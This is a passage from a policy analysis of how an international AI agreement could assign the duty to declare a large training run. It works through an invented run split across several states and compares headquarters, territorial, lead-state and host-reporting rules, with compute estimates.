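Under Finke's assumption about membership, Singapore would be outside the agreement, so M could be a state like Singapore, where Manus moved its headquarters in 2025. Under the headquarters rule, no state would then have to declare the run, even though every researcher and every chip is in a member state. A developer could therefore avoid the duty by moving only its senior managers.

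If every linked state must declare, M's absence from the agreement makes little difference, because four declarations remain and add up to 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The registry would get the same total if M were in the agreement but C and D each declared only the part of the run computed on its territory (3 × 1.6 + 0.9 + 0.7), so the total alone would not show which had happened.

The tax order passes the duty to R, either because the group names the subsidiary as surrogate parent or because R requires a local report. The duty would not normally pass to C or D, because a company that only rents computing power in a state usually has no taxable presence there. Joint sponsorship also still works if P is the second sponsor, but if M would have been the second sponsor, R is solely responsible.

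R may still have little to declare, because the parent's managers may keep the code and the finished weights in M, and M may forbid them to release either. R can order the subsidiary to report what it holds, which would at least include its contracts and the researchers' own records. Direct filing has the same limit, because R can compel the subsidiary but has no power over the managers in M.

M could also accept the duty without joining. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could follow their agreement through separate arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but already accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. If M agreed to similar terms, the headquarters rule would work again.

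Member states could put some pressure on M. Under Scher and colleagues' Article VI, sales of AI chips to non-members would normally be refused. Companies from M could still rent chips in member states, where inspectors monitor the machines, but Scher and colleagues mention banning such rentals as a possible further step. If rentals were banned, C and D would have to decide whether the subsidiary in R was a customer from M. The American remote-access rule would treat it as one because of its parent, while an incorporation test would not. The import ban proposed by Trager and colleagues raises the same question about the finished model.

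Removing M from the agreement is a harsh test of the headquarters rule, so it is fair to test the rules with R removed instead. The incorporation rule then fails, but M still declares the run under the headquarters rule and the tax order. Joint sponsorship also becomes difficult, because the subsidiary has no state of nationality inside the agreement. In seabed mining, a company in that position can't get a contract. For training runs, the drafters would have to decide whether P could answer for the run alone or whether data centres should refuse the work.

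A rule with a single connecting factor therefore fails whenever the state it points to is missing. The any-link rule and the fallback order still work if any one state is missing, but the any-link rule counts the run several times.

### Four repairs compared

Drafters could repair these rules in several ways. The table shows what each repair would do by itself for the invented run.

| Repair | Computing split between C and D | Several states declare | M has not joined | The developer tells nobody |
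|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the whole run | helps if C and D learn about each other's part | no help | no help | no help |
| One number for each run | no help | helps | no help | helps only if data centres refuse work without a number |
| Lead state with fallbacks | helps, because the lead state looks at the whole run | helps | helps | no help |
| Duty on host states to report computers and their use | helps | no help | helps | reveals the computing but not the model |

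### A threshold for the whole run

If the threshold applied to the whole run, C and D would both have to declare it, because each hosts part of a run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and colleagues' draft may already work this way. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, without reference to location, so work on one model in two countries is a single run.

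C would have difficulty learning about the computing in D. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a cloud company's records cover only its own machines, and that a customer can divide its work among several providers or countries. Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but Ansari notes that accuracy falls when a customer spreads the training across providers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. C would have to rely on the subsidiary to disclose the other site, or on the registry to match the reports.

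Drafters could instead lower the threshold for each territory. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar margin for a related problem, in which small violations of different kinds add up to a large one. They would set the limit for each kind at, for example, half the overall limit. With a threshold of 0.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, C and D would both have to declare their parts. But a developer could then spread the run evenly over four states, with 0.4 × 10²⁶ in each. The number of states it needs is the size of the run divided by the threshold, rounded up:

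- with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, two states;
- with 0.5 × 10²⁶, four states;
- with 10²⁵, 16 states;
- with 10²², the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft, 16,000 states.

A threshold of 10²² FLOP would therefore eliminate the gap. It would also require a report on any run that 16 H100s can complete in about a week, which is a heavy burden for an agreement concerned only with the largest models.

A developer can also split a run over time. Scher and colleagues define post-training, the further training of a model after its initial training, as a separate run. Suppose the subsidiary performs 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in C, copies the weights to D and describes the remaining 0.7 × 10²⁶ as post-training. It could then argue that these were two runs, each below the threshold. To prevent this, the threshold should apply to a model's total training compute, as California's does by counting later fine-tuning.

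States also need to count operations in the same way. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues use the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total in the format the developer used, whichever is higher. If C and D used different methods, their figures might not add up to the developer's total.

### One number and one lead state

If the run had a single identification number, the registry would count its 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP only once, however many of the five linked states reported it. The registry could also use the number to compare the states' reports. If M declared 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP but the reports from C and D added up to only 1.3 × 10²⁶, the registry could ask whether there was a third site.

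An agreement could name a lead state that must apply for a run's number and answer questions about the run, and list the states that would replace it, in order. The number alone does not identify the lead state. For the invented run, the order might be M, R, C, D and P. M comes first because the managers there can demand information from the whole group, and R second because the researchers are there. C and D follow in order of their shares of the computing. P comes last because the parent may have little there beyond its registration.

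The deadlines would have to be short. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge another party's concern about its compliance and five days to clarify it. If each state in the order also had five days to accept the lead, the duty would pass from M to D within 15 days. The registry could finish this before the run began and should publish the result so that no state could claim to be waiting for another.

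The duty should pass to the next state in the order when a member state does nothing, as well as when a state has not joined. Otherwise a lax government in M could block the declaration more effectively by joining the agreement than by staying out. The states further down the order would have some reason to complain about having to do M's work.

The order would also help if M left the agreement. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, while MIRI would require twelve. With four months' notice, a six-month run that started on the day M gave notice would continue for two months after M left. R could take over as lead state under the same number if the registry already had M's declaration.

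### Reports from the states where the computers stand

A duty on host states would require the least new drafting, because MIRI's and Miotti's texts already have states report hardware. It would also be hard to evade for a run of this size. With H100s at 40% of their maximum speed, the part computed in C takes:

0.9 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 989 × 10¹²) = 2.3 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

That is about 63 million chip-hours, or 26,000 chips working for 100 days. The part in D takes about 49 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips over the same period. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, so other states might discover both sites even if C and D reported nothing.

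The hosts' reports would not give the exact size of the run. At full speed, the same 112 million chip-hours would amount to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips might also have spent part of the time answering users' questions. A host state could show that a large run was possible, but it would need the developer's records to show what happened.

Ansari describes a proposal in which cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without seeing the customer's data or code. If warnings were required at half of 10²⁶ FLOP, the companies in C and D would both issue one. The registry could then ask the subsidiary whether the jobs belonged to one run.

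*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes an approach that starts from the data centre's total capacity. The operator accounts for what its chips have done until too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. If the agreement records runs but does not forbid them, C could require the operator to account for enough chip-hours that no run above the threshold could be missing from the register. A run spread over several countries could still go undetected, so the registry would have to add up the unexplained chip-hours across member states.

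Host states are also the only ones that can admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present at the training facility. The invented run has two such facilities, and M has no power to let anyone into either. If a rule made M solely responsible, C and D would have to promise access separately.

### The case for each rule

The main advantage of a parent-based rule is that one company usually knows about the whole run. The managers in M approved it, paid for it and can demand records from the subsidiary. Dividing the computing among more countries or forming more subsidiaries doesn't change who those managers are. A company can move its managers, as Manus showed, but that is more disruptive than signing a contract with another data centre.

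A parent-based rule also suits an agreement with few members. MIRI's draft would start with the United States and China, where most of the largest developers have their headquarters. With a parent-based rule, it could cover an American group's run in Norway and a Chinese group's run in Malaysia from the first day. A territorial rule would not cover either run until its host country joined. The host countries might object to reports about data centres in their territory, as European governments objected to American orders in 1982. Their objection would be weaker if the home state only asked the parent's managers for information.

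The drawback is that a few governments would write most of the declarations, and they might regard the developers as national assets. In the invented case, C and D would have to trust M's account of what had happened on their own territory. Joint ventures without a controlling parent, and groups whose home state did not join the agreement, would need another rule.

A territorial rule avoids most disputes about companies. C can count the chips in a building, order the operator to explain their use, and cut off the electricity without knowing who owns the subsidiary or whether the name on the contract is genuine. The rule works for developers from any country, including countries that have not joined the agreement. A company can change its headquarters during a run without affecting C's duty, but moving 26,000 chips would interrupt the run and be difficult to hide.

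A developer can avoid the territorial rule by training in a state outside the agreement. Baker and colleagues list the participation of every state that hosts large-scale computing among the open challenges for verification, and suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative states. If members sold no advanced chips to non-members, as MIRI's draft intends, a developer would have few places to train outside the agreement, and the territorial rule would be much stronger. But if non-members already had large clusters, or could make or smuggle enough chips, the territorial rule would miss the runs there, and only a rule based on the company could bring them into the register.

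Small host states would also have more work under a territorial rule. C might have only a few officials who could check a report on tens of thousands of chips. Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would monitor firms for states that want it to, and a registry could offer C and D similar help.

For the invented run, it is better to divide the declaration. C and D would report the computers, dates and chip-hours, and the lead state would describe the model and give the total FLOP, all under one number. If M had not joined, R would take the lead. If M then prevented the parent from releasing the code, the register would still show the run's approximate size, when and where it took place, and which company rented the computers.
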